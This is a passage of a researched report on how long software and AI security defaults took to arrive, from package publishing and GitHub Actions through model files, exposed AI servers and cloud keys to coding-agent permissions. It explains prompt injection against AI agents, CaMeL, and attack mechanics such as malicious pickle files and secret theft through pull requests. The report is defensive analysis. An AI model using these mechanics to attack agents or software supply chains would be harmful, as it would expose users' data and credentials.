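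After that change, npm still allowed tokens that skip two-factor login. Until July 2026, a thief who stole one with the necessary permissions could create more tokens or add a new maintainer, and so keep control of a package after its owner had revoked the original token. GitHub ended this by requiring a second factor for such changes (*Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens*, 2026). In January 2027 it also plans to stop these tokens from publishing directly. Programs will still be able to use them to upload a release, but a maintainer will have to approve it with a second factor.

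### How trusted publishing works

Trusted publishing does away with the stored token. Suppose a project builds its packages on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs, and publishes them on PyPI:

1. The maintainer tells PyPI which GitHub repository and which workflow (a file listing the commands to run) may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement of identity that names the repository and the workflow.
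3. The workflow sends this statement to PyPI, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the names with those the maintainer entered.
4. If they match, PyPI returns a credential that can publish the package for 15 minutes.

The maintainer has no password or key to store, replace or lose, but anyone who can start the workflow may be able to publish. In April 2026 an attacker released a malicious version of the npm package intercom-client by adding a label that started the package's real publishing workflow, then deleted the record of the run. Maintainers can reduce this risk by naming a protected "environment" in step 1. GitHub then holds the publishing job until a condition is met, such as approval by a second person.

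Trusted publishing also made it easier to sign packages. In November 2024 PyPI began accepting attestations, signed statements that link a package to the workflow and the version of the source code that produced it. According to Sigstore, the project behind the signing system, PyPI projects produce attestations by default if they use trusted publishing and the standard GitHub publishing tool. Those projects therefore had no lag between the safeguard's release on PyPI and its use by default. An attestation shows where a package came from, but it can't show whether an attacker interfered with the build before the signing step.

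| Safeguard | PyPI | npm |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login available | May 2019 | October 2017 |
| Two-factor login required | New users August 2023, everyone January 2024 | Most-used packages during 2022, default for new packages December 2025 |
| Trusted publishing available | April 2023 | July 2025 |
| Signed attestations available | November 2024 | 2023, under the name "provenance" |
| Long-lived publishing tokens | Still common in May 2026 | Classic tokens revoked December 2025, direct publishing without a second factor to end January 2027 |
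| Old releases closed to new files | July 2026 | Not needed, because each npm version is a single file |

PyPI offered trusted publishing more than two years before npm did, but npm has gone further in getting rid of old tokens. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) says the company had intended to let trusted publishing spread on npm at its own pace, but changed its plan after the attacks of 2025.

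### Who uses it, and who objects

Three years after PyPI introduced trusted publishing, most projects that could probably use it did not. Nesbitt (2026), in *GitHub Actions security in Python packages*, examined about 56,000 GitHub repositories that publish to PyPI with the standard tool. About 22% had switched, while some 44,000 kept a stored token, including SQLAlchemy, a database library with 335 million downloads a month.

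Trusted publishing reached 22% of repositories in three years, which means that about 8% of the remaining repositories switched each year. At that rate, 95% of repositories would use it by about 2060. The pace could easily change, and if popular projects switched earlier than obscure ones, the share of downloads it protects is higher than 22%. Still, npm's experience suggests that a registry will have to set an end date for stored tokens to eliminate them by 2050.

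Some maintainers have good reasons not to switch. PyPI's version did not support workflows that several projects share, so some projects had to keep their tokens. In September 2025 npm supported only GitHub Actions and GitLab's similar service. Customers of another build service, CircleCI, had to replace their npm tokens at least every 90 days while the company sought npm's approval, according to CircleCI's *npm is seeing error code E401 / 401 unauthorized from NPM registry*.

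snarky.ca's *How to publish to PyPI using GitHub Actions securely* criticises people who shame maintainers into moving to GitHub Actions just to get trusted publishing, and argues that a maintainer whose current method is secure has no need to change it. That argument is reasonable for someone who publishes by hand with a passkey, but weaker for someone whose build system has stored the same token for years.

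### Deploying to the cloud without stored keys

In late 2021, GitHub began letting companies use the same exchange of identity for a temporary credential when GitHub Actions installs software on their cloud servers. In its November 2026 study, Datadog measured how many of its customers that deploy from GitHub Actions have stopped using stored keys.

| Cloud provider | Only keyless login | Keyless login and stored keys | Only stored keys |
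|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Google Cloud | 22% | 13% | 65% |
| Azure | 5% | 52% | 43% |

On AWS, the share of organisations using only keyless login rose from 37% in 2024 to 45% in 2025. On Azure, 57% use keyless login somewhere, but only 5% use it exclusively, because nearly all of those that have adopted it still have at least one workflow that uses a stored key. Adding keyless login is evidently much easier than finding and removing every use of stored keys.

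### Moving the risk to GitHub Actions

Trusted publishing makes a package about as secure as the workflow that publishes it. Nesbitt's *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026) mainly criticizes registries for taking trust that was spread over thousands of maintainers' credentials and concentrating it in one build service. PyPI also accepts GitLab and Google Cloud, but most trusted publishing on the big registries comes from GitHub.

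Nesbitt's list of recent attacks includes six that put malicious releases on PyPI between December 2024 and May 2026. In three, the attackers stole stored tokens from a build system. In one, they used a long-lived token that had leaked some other way, so trusted publishing would have stopped the attack. In the other two, they controlled the project's real workflow, and trusted publishing either failed or would not have helped.

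The attack on Ultralytics, an image-recognition library, shows the difference. The attackers first got its publishing workflow to build and upload two malicious versions containing cryptocurrency-mining software. They later uploaded two more directly, using a token stolen from the build system. Without a stored token, they could not have uploaded the second pair that way, but the first pair would still have gone out. The criticism is therefore a good reason to secure GitHub Actions, but not to keep stored tokens, since an intruder in a build system can steal those too.

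### How strangers could run code with a project's secrets

Anyone can copy a public project on GitHub, change the copy (called a fork) and propose the change to the owners in a pull request. Projects usually test these proposals automatically. When the ordinary trigger, `pull_request`, starts the test, GitHub withholds the project's secrets from it and gives it read-only access to the project.

A second trigger, `pull_request_target`, gives the workflow the project's secrets and often permission to make changes. It is meant for jobs such as labelling pull requests, and by default it runs only the project's own code. But if a developer sets the workflow to download and test a stranger's code, the stranger can hide a command in the test script that copies the secrets. The command runs as soon as the pull request is opened, without a maintainer having to accept the change.

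GitHub Security Lab's *Preventing pwn requests* warned of this combination in 2021. Developers kept using it, often to test proposals that needed a password for a private service. In November 2024 an attacker used it to steal a maintainer's token from SpotBugs, a tool for finding errors in Java programs. Four months later that token helped the attacker compromise tj-actions, a component in the workflows of about 23,000 repositories, and expose their secrets.

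In early 2026 attackers used the same weakness against Trivy, a popular security scanner. Cipriani (2026) points out in *GitHub Actions is a trap* that Trivy's workflow followed a pattern that GitHub's 2021 article had given as an example of what not to do. The attackers then altered Trivy's GitHub component so that it stole secrets from other projects. Among these were PyPI tokens, which they used to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, which connects programs to AI models, and Telnyx, a communications library.

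Publicity had a limited effect on how carefully developers wrote their workflows. Nesbitt repeatedly scanned the most important PyPI projects and found that several kinds of risky setting became about 15% less common during April 2026, when two attacks were in the news. Over the next two weeks, without a comparable attack, these settings became slightly more common.

### From the 2021 warning to a default

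GitHub staff had argued that safer defaults would break existing workflows. Nesbitt accepted this argument for private projects, where a broken workflow mostly hurts its owner, but said that public projects were different because their users bear much of the risk.

In December 2025, GitHub made a small first change by having `pull_request_target` always take its workflow from the project's main branch. Attackers could no longer trigger an old, vulnerable version left on another branch (GitHub, *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, 2025).

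GitHub (2026) did not block the dangerous case by default until 18 June 2026, when it released version 7 of `checkout`, the standard step that downloads code into a workflow. Unless developers change the setting, this version refuses to fetch code from a stranger's pull request if the workflow has access to secrets. GitHub planned to add the same protection to older supported versions on 16 July, though the newsletter Main Branch gives the date as 20 July. The setting that turns the protection off is called `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout`, a name that reviewers should notice.

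GitHub introduced this block and made it the default on the same day, so the lag is zero by the usual measure. Counted from the 2021 warning, the lag is nearly five years, during which developers had nothing but written advice.

The July update reached workflows that requested `checkout` by a general label, such as "version 4", which GitHub could point to new code, but not workflows that specified one exact copy. Yet security specialists recommend exact copies for components from other developers, because attackers compromised tj-actions and Trivy by moving such labels to malicious code. Nesbitt found that 91% of the Python repositories using outside components used a movable label for at least one of them.

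The block also leaves other routes open. A workflow can still download a stranger's code with a different command, or start when someone posts a comment. In April 2026, someone with a two-day-old GitHub account commented on elementary-data, a data-monitoring tool, and hid a command in the comment. The project's workflow ran the command, and a malicious release was on PyPI ten minutes later.

That attack also depended on an old default that let the project's workflows change its code unless someone restricted them. GitHub made read-only permission the default for new repositories in February 2023, but many older ones kept the broad setting (GitHub, 2023). In Nesbitt's scan, about 102,000 repositories had at least one workflow that didn't set its own permissions and so used the repository's default. Some of these repositories are new or have safer settings that the scan couldn't detect, so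 the number at risk is lower.

GitHub has since planned a stronger default for public repositories. *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced that GitHub would block the trigger entirely in these repositories unless the owner explicitly allowed it. GitHub postponed the start from 2 November to 2 December and scheduled two two-hour trial blocks so that owners could see what would break. As of 5 December, GitHub does not appear to have confirmed that the permanent block took effect.

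### Closing old releases on PyPI

A PyPI release can consist of several files, for instance one for each type of computer. Until July 2026, maintainers could add files to a release years after publishing it, and so could anyone who stole their token. A developer who stayed on an old, trusted version might therefore have installed a malicious file uploaded only minutes earlier.

In January 2024, PyPI's developers discussed closing old releases to new files. The idea stalled because some projects added files to existing releases when a new version of Python came out. The developers resumed the discussion in March 2026, after the attacks on LiteLLM and Telnyx, and this time measured how many projects would have to change. Of the 15,000 most popular packages, only 56 had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release, according to PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14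 days* (2026).

According to the forum thread *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, across all projects in roughly a year, 1,295 added a file to a release that was at least 14 days old, and 2,478 to one that was at least a day old. A one-day limit would therefore have affected almost twice as many projects as a 14-day limit. Projects affected by the 14-day limit can publish a new version instead.

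PyPI adopted the 14-day rule in July 2026, two and a half years after the first discussion. It knew of no attack that had used the weakness. One participant in the thread had argued that breaking existing practice needs strong justification, and the low numbers helped provide that justification. Another argued that PyPI could lift the rule later but could not undo an attack that the rule would have prevented. The rule broke at least one maintainer's nightly test, which kept uploading the same version number to PyPI's practice site.

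## Model files, AI servers and AI access keys, 2022 to 2026

AI developers share trained models as other programmers share packages, and opening a stranger's model can be just as risky as installing a stranger's package. Until January 2025, PyTorch, the leading software for building AI models, by default ran any code in a model file. Python's manual had warned for more than twenty years against opening such files from strangers. Popular programs for running AI also came without a login, and Microsoft still creates AI services with long-lived keys that most customers leave active.

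### How opening a model file runs code

A trained model consists mainly of numbers called weights. PyTorch has traditionally saved them with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing almost any object in a program. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python runs them when it loads the file.

As Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *DITTO*, a malicious file needs very few instructions:

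1. The file imports a function by name. The attacker chooses `posix.system`, which runs commands on the computer.
2. It supplies the text of a command, such as one that sends saved passwords to the attacker.
3. It calls the function with that text.

The command runs while the model loads, so, like an npm install script, it works even if the victim never uses what they downloaded. Python can't block all such instructions without breaking harmless models, which also import and call functions to rebuild their parts.

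Python's *3.14.6 Security*, a page from the manual for version 2.2, already advised against opening pickle data of dubious origin. It added that one of Python's own modules did so by default with web cookies, a "huge security hole". In May 2003 the Python developer akuchling (2003) replaced the page's long discussion with the warning "Never unpickle data received from an untrusted or unauthenticated source."

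PyTorch appeared more than a decade later and used pickle anyway, largely because it was convenient. Hugging Face runs the largest public collection of models, and its *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes the danger as an acceptable risk while the field was young. That was reasonable when researchers mostly opened their own files or a colleague's, but much less so once people routinely downloaded models from strangers. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites malicious models on Hugging Face that stole credentials or gave an attacker remote control of the computer.

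### PyTorch's restricted loading

PyTorch 1.13, released on 28 October 2022, introduced an option called `weights_only` (PyTorch, 2022). With the option on, PyTorch calls only functions on a short approved list when it loads a file, instead of importing whatever the file names. From version 2.4, PyTorch warned users that the default would change. Version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025, turned the option on by default (PyTorch, 2025). The lag was two years and three months, compared with more than six years for Office's macro block.

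*BC-Breaking Change*, a notice by the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki, described how the change would affect saved files. Files with only ordinary weights still load. Files with some other kinds of data load only after the user approves each kind, and the error message includes instructions for doing so. Files that store a whole model, including its structure, fail to load unless the user turns restricted loading off. To justify the disruption, the notice cited a recent case in which an intern at ByteDance had reportedly attacked the training of large models by hiding code in their saved copies.

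Developers who turned on `weights_only` before it became the default were not fully protected. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) records that in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run commands even with the option on. Version 2.6 fixed the flaw. The flaw probably doesn't explain the wait for the new default, since the notice about that change doesn't mention it.

The new default also doesn't protect everyone who installs the new version. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories (a repository holds a model and its related files) that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), restricted loading would refuse at least one model. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Some libraries, such as the text-analysis library Flair, avoid these refusals by turning restricted loading off in their own code.

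Flair's maintainers turn off `weights_only` explicitly, but people who use Flair just call its normal loading function and may never learn that PyTorch has a safer setting. The default has effectively not changed for them.

PyTorch's tool for fetching models together with their code had a similar weakness. It used to run code from unfamiliar repositories after only showing a warning. According to PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.11.0*, it now prompts the user first, the same change Chrome made for unencrypted sites.

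### Scanning for malicious models

Hugging Face also scans pickle files and labels the suspicious ones. Qin and colleagues found scan results for 8,859 files in popular new repositories. About a third were labeled "caution", and 21 were labeled "unsafe". The researchers classified all 21 as harmless.

They also tested PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, on 706 harmless models, and it flagged a quarter of them. If users see so many false warnings, they will probably learn to ignore them, as Office users did with macro warnings. Scanners also miss real attacks. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners, in one case by calling a forbidden function indirectly.

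Better scanners may help. Qin and colleagues built one that caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of the harmless ones. But they assembled the benchmark themselves, and attackers have not yet had time to look for ways around the scanner.

### A format that can't contain code

In September 2022, a month before PyTorch introduced restricted loading, Hugging Face released safetensors, a format that stores a short description of the weights followed by the raw numbers. The file contains no instructions for a program to run when it loads the weights. Like Go's package system, safetensors removes the dangerous feature instead of restricting access to it. This makes the format less flexible, because it can't store arbitrary Python objects, so the program needs to get the model's code from somewhere else.

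By April 2026 safetensors was the default format for sharing models on Hugging Face. In July, PyTorch (2026) released version 2.13, which opens these files without a separate library. Hugging Face had said in April it was working with PyTorch's developers on using the format to save models too. Its staff, quoted in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project*, described the aim as a safe format "everywhere by default", which suggests they didn't think the work was finished.

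Three studies measured how common the older formats still were on Hugging Face. The earliest is *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024).

| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* | 22,834 model files | 59% used pickle or another format the study considers unsafe |
| Kellas and colleagues, March 2025 | All repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month | 44.9% contained pickle, 21% contained only pickle |
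| Qin and colleagues, July 2025 to June 2026 | 10,023 repositories created that year with more than 1,000 downloads a month | 9.3% contained pickle |

Pickle's share was 44.9% among all popular repositories and, about a year later, 9.3% among new ones only. Because the figures cover different groups, they don't measure a fall in pickle's overall share. Together they suggest that most new projects have switched while many existing ones haven't.

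Owners who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle file for people with older software. In March 2025, repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month, compared with over 400 million for those with only pickle. These totals don't show which file people opened, so they can't show how many remained at risk. The most popular new repository containing a pickle file came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month.

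### Ray adds a login

Ray is a program that spreads AI work across a group of computers, called a cluster. Until November 2025, its free version had no built-in login, so anyone who could connect to its control page could run code on the cluster.

Saglam (2025) explains in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* that users could protect Ray by keeping it on a private network or putting another program that requires a login in front of it. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, considered this sufficient in trusted environments but not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted clusters. It had already built a similar login into its paid service.

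This resembles Amazon's argument that version 1 of its server metadata service was "fully secure". The weakness in both arguments is that they rely on customers to set up everything else correctly.

Ray 2.52 added login with a shared secret token. Saglam called it "opt-out", but it was off unless the user turned it on. Six days after the announcement, GitHub's *GHSA-GX77-XGC2-4888* (2025) listed this default itself as a vulnerability.

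According to Ray's documentation, the default changes in two steps. From version 2.59, Ray creates a token automatically when a script starts a new cluster on a single computer. But if `ray start --head`, the command for starting a cluster by hand, finds no token, it prints a warning and still runs without a login. From version 2.61, every cluster requires a token unless its owner turns the login off, and the command fails without one.

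Ray released version 2.56.1 around mid-July 2026, so the lag was at least eight months even for single computers. Version 2.61 had apparently not come out by early December, so the lag for larger clusters had not yet ended.

Ray is therefore protecting the least exposed users first, for a practical reason. On one computer, Ray can create and use the token automatically. On a cluster of fifty computers, the owner has to copy the same token to each one, and any computer without it can't join. A delay of some months gives owners time to prepare.

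The final default will be the weaker kind of enforced default, because owners can still turn the login off. Ray makes this hard to do by accident, since the owner must change a setting on every computer, and if one computer's setting differs, the connection fails instead of continuing without a login. However, the token is a credential that never expires, and Ray sends it as readable text unless the owner adds encryption.

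### Ollama and the problem of counting open servers

Ollama lets people run AI models on their own computers. By default, it accepts connections only from the same computer, so a login would add little for most users. Owners can open it to other machines, for instance to share a powerful computer with colleagues, but Ollama doesn't require a password from those machines. If the computer is reachable from the internet, strangers can use the models too.

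Estimates of how many people have done this vary widely. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack, 2026) repeated a search that Cisco's security researchers had made seven months earlier in Shodan, a database of internet-connected devices. Censys's *Ollama Drama* (2025) and SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* used Censys's internet scans. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted servers open without a login. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) reported an estimate by the security company Cyera.

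| Date | Who counted | Ollama servers found |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Cisco, using Shodan | 1,139 |
| September 2025 | Censys | 10,600 |
| By early 2026 | SentinelLABS and Censys, in repeated scans | 175,000 |
| February 2026 | LeakIX | About 12,000 |
| April 2026 | insecurestack, using Shodan | Over 25,000 |
| May 2026 | Cyera | Over 300,000 |

The estimates from 2026 alone differ by a factor of 25. Repeated scans may count one computer several times if its internet address changes. The two Shodan searches used the same query, but insecurestack notes that Shodan has become better at recognising Ollama, which accounts for part of the 22-fold rise. The number of open servers has probably grown, but these figures don't show how fast.

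Strangers can't use every server they can reach. Censys sent two test questions to each of the 10,600 servers it found, and only 1,500 answered at least one. The 1,500 figure is the relevant one for someone who wants to use a model for free.

In May 2026, Cyera described a vulnerability that let a stranger send Ollama a specially made model file and read private data from the server's memory. The file used GGUF, a format that, like safetensors, is meant to contain only data and no instructions, but the Ollama code that read the file had a bug. LeakIX points out that requiring a login wouldn't prevent such bugs but would keep strangers from reaching them.

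SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* reports that 48% of the 175,000 open servers supported tool calling, which lets a model run code or fetch data through other programs.

Ollama doesn't appear to have introduced an option to require a login by December 2026, so its lag by the usual measure hasn't begun. Ray's lag looks short because the same measure leaves out the years when Ray had no login to turn on.

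### Model Context Protocol servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI models to tools such as email accounts and databases. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 without a standard login. A revision in March 2025 added one but left it optional.

Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer, where the AI program starts them and connects to them directly. As with Ollama, a login adds little there. But developers who put an MCP server on the internet have to add the login themselves. Forgetting it could be worse than leaving Ollama open, because a stranger might get access to the email account or database connected to the server.

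### Keys that come with the service

Most companies rent access to AI models from a cloud provider. Their programs can log in with temporary credentials or with a long-lived key, which is quicker to set up.

Datadog found in its November 2026 study that the three largest cloud providers handle these keys differently:

- **Azure:** Microsoft creates AI resources with long-lived keys ready to use, and 97% of organisations leave this unchanged.
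- **Google Cloud:** Nearly half of the organisations that use Google's Gemini models use long-lived Gemini keys.
- **AWS:** Among organisations that use Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, 17% use long-lived Bedrock keys.

The Azure figure isn't directly comparable with the other two because it shows how many organisations have keys available, while the Google and Amazon figures show how many use them. Some Azure customers may use only temporary credentials. The ready-made keys are an unnecessary risk for these customers, but few of them seem to have turned the keys off.

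The Amazon figure probably makes Bedrock look safer than it is. It covers only keys made for Bedrock, but a program can also call Bedrock with an ordinary AWS access key, which can be just as long-lived. In September 2026, 30% of the AWS users with access keys had one more than three years old, up from 20% in 2023.

Microsoft was therefore creating long-lived AI keys by default while it was making multi-factor login compulsory for people who manage Azure. SentinelOne's *The Convergence of Cloud Secrets & AI Risk* (2026) reports that the number of AI-related keys rose by about 140% in a year across more than 11,000 customer environments, though part of that rise reflects wider use of AI.

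### A $14,000 bill in one day

InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole access keys from one of its servers and used them to run Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock. The bill for one day was $14,000.

The agency had been experimenting with a chatbot that used a small, cheap version of Claude, and it expected to pay less than $100. But its keys gave full access to Bedrock. In 2025 AWS had also stopped requiring customers to turn on each model before using it, so every model was available by default. This change made the default less protective, as Microsoft's change to Word's macro settings did in 2007.

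The stolen keys were ordinary AWS access keys, so the agency wouldn't be counted in Datadog's 17%. The agency could have used temporary credentials, which AWS has offered for more than a decade, and limited them to the one model it needed.

Stolen AI access is unusually easy to turn into money. A thief who mines cryptocurrency with a stolen cloud key has to start servers and keep them running unnoticed. With an AI key, the thief can immediately sell access to the models while the victim pays for each request.

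AWS's spending alerts were too slow to help, because they rely on billing data that can be 24 hours old. AWS records each request to a model within minutes, and customers can use these records for faster alerts. But they have to set those alerts up themselves, and a small company that expects a $15 bill has little reason to think of it.

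## Permissions and isolation for AI agents, 2022 to 2026

The thieves who ran up the $14,000 bill first had to steal a key, but an AI agent already holds its user's keys, so an attacker may only need to hide instructions in something the agent reads. Developers can limit the damage by restricting what an agent can do without permission and which files and websites it can reach. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had such limits on by default by August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Code has offered similar isolation since October 2025, but it was still off by default a year later.

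### How hidden instructions reach an agent

A language model receives one stream of text containing its user's request and any emails, web pages or documents it reads. Nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from material to work on. If a stranger's email contains an instruction, the model may follow it against its user's wishes, which is called prompt injection.

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database mistakes data for commands. Early examples mostly involved people typing instructions into a chatbot themselves. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that instructions hidden in a web page could also control an AI assistant that read the page. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison wrote that he had seen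 "alarmingly little progress" in the two and a half years since the discussion began.

Willison calls the most dangerous combination of abilities the "lethal trifecta": the agent can see private data, reads text from strangers and can send messages out. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an association of AI developers, gives the example of an email assistant that receives a stranger's instructions to collect sensitive emails and forward them. The theft fails if the assistant reads only messages from trusted senders, can't open the sensitive emails or can write only to approved addresses.

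Most coding agents work with a company's code and often its saved passwords, read documentation and bug reports written by strangers, and run commands that can connect to the internet. Requiring a login on the tool servers they use doesn't keep out strangers' text, because a legitimate server can return it.

In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a May 2026 article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar described the threat as still mostly theoretical because the best-known cases were research demonstrations. But he also cited a Google study of public web pages that found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025.

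Developers have trained models to resist injected instructions and added filters to detect them. These defences usually work. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in one benchmark about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt and try 100 times. McKerchar cites a study of 12 proposed defences in which human testers defeated every one.

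Other safeguards therefore assume that someone will eventually fool the model. An agent can ask its user before doing anything risky. The operating system can run the agent in a sandbox that restricts which files and websites its commands can reach. A third approach keeps untrusted text from deciding which actions the agent takes; CaMeL is the best-known example.

### How CaMeL works

Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published CaMeL in 2025. It builds on an earlier design by Willison that divides the work between two models. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes from Monday's meeting and email a summary to Maria:

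1. A planning model sees the request and a description of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and emails the summary to Maria.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It passes the notes to a second model, which writes the summary but can't use any tools.
3. The software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before each action. A rule might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

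If the notes contain a hidden instruction to email a stranger, the second model may be fooled, but it cannot send email. The planning model never receives the instruction, so its program contains no step that emails the stranger. The attacker could still make the summary misleading, because CaMeL protects the choice of actions, not the accuracy of the text.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent gives tasks to several others. One of the researchers is also an author of CaMeL. The team ran 949 test cases on each of five models and counted how often an injected instruction succeeded.

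| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL in every agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

The remaining successful attacks all came from one agent passing untrusted text to another as if it were an instruction. Once the agents had separate channels for instructions and data, no attack succeeded.

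CaMeL also made the agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, it reduced the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The extra protection between agents lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two. This is partly because the planning model has to write its program before it sees any data. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to tell it in advance what format each tool's output would take.

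Two older models account for nearly all of the average reduction in attacks. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL stopped few or no attacks in this test but still kept the agents from completing more than a tenth of the tasks. On these numbers alone, a vendor would have little reason to adopt it. However, the test used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score may not hold against attackers who adapt. CaMeL protects the agent's plan whether or not the model recognises an attack, so its advantage should be greater against a determined attacker than on a benchmark.

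A simplified version of CaMeL may not provide the same protection. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, tested a control that borrowed CaMeL's central idea but checked only the commands an agent ran. The control did not clearly reduce attacks across five models. *INFUSE* did not test the full design, so this result is not evidence against it.

McKerchar wrote in May 2026 that no mainstream agent had adopted CaMeL or similar designs, and that nobody had built a version ready for everyday products.

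### What coding agents do on a new installation

Codex and Claude Code can both edit files and run commands on the user's computer, but their defaults differ. The table combines OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as it stood in June 2026, with Anthropic's documentation from October and November. The table covers sessions that a person starts in a terminal.

| | Codex, June 2026 | Claude Code, October–November 2026 |
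|---|---|---|
| Work inside the project folder | Needs no approval | Needs no routine approval, but a second AI model reviews actions |
| When the user must approve | Before editing files elsewhere, using the network or taking destructive actions through connected tools | When the user has set a rule that requires it, or the second model keeps blocking actions |
| Isolation of commands | On | Off |
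| Network access for commands | Off | Open, unless the second model blocks an action |

Codex's default therefore removes one part of the lethal trifecta, at least for the commands Codex runs. Codex's web search normally uses stored copies of pages instead of live ones, which reduces exposure to injected text but doesn't eliminate it. Read-only mode is Codex's recommended starting point for folders without version history, where mistakes are harder to undo.

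OpenAI's *Sandbox & approvals* (August 2025) already describes a default in which Codex works freely in the project folder but needs approval to leave it or use the network. OpenAI also runs a version of Codex in isolated containers on its own servers. *Agent internet access* explains that this version has no internet access by default because of risks such as prompt injection and stolen code. Users can turn access on, preferably only for the sites they need.

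Claude Code's defaults have changed more.

| Date | Change in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic releases it with approval required for editing files, running commands and using the network |
| October 2025 | Anthropic adds a sandbox as an option |
| March 2026 | Anthropic adds auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions, as an option |
| 14 August 2026 | Auto mode becomes the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans |
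| By 28 September 2026 | Auto mode becomes the default on every plan, from version 2.1.283 |

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explained that developers at first had to turn the new mode on themselves. It became the default in under five months for individuals and about six months for companies. In August, Anthropic promised to extend the default to the remaining customers within about a month. It came close, since *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) already described version 2.1.283 on 28 September.

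Anthropic's *permission modes* lists some exceptions. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law still start with manual approval. So do automated runs with nobody present to answer a prompt. In those runs, Claude Code blocks any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance, which is a fail-safe default in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense. People who had already chosen another mode keep it, although Claude Code may prompt them once about switching.

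Isolation also tends to be off by default in other agents. McKerchar found that most offered some kind of sandbox but that users often had to turn it on. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, could run its tools in a separate container for each session but did not do so by default.

### Do people read approval prompts?

By default, Claude Code originally required the user's approval for nearly every risky action. Anthropic thought this was workable because most users were programmers who could understand the commands. But the approval prompts came so often that users stopped paying attention to them within weeks.

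Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and users should approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, which suggests they are willing to object when the question is infrequent and the answer matters.

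Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

In this experiment, the testers blocked only six commands that auto mode missed. Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

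The testers, however, worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. A developer working on a live payment system would probably read more carefully. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to systems in use. The experiment is better evidence about routine prompts than about rare prompts that appear before important changes.

Many users had already turned off some or all of the prompts. In June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off altogether. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, describes the same habit across coding agents in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*. Like the pension plan that took 12% of pay, this default was too demanding for many people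 to accept.

Anthropic estimates that a developer may have to answer dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, whereas most Chrome users rarely see the browser's warning about unencrypted sites. The Frontier Model Forum worries that prompts people click through without reading may create only "the illusion of oversight".

### Is an automatic reviewer safer?

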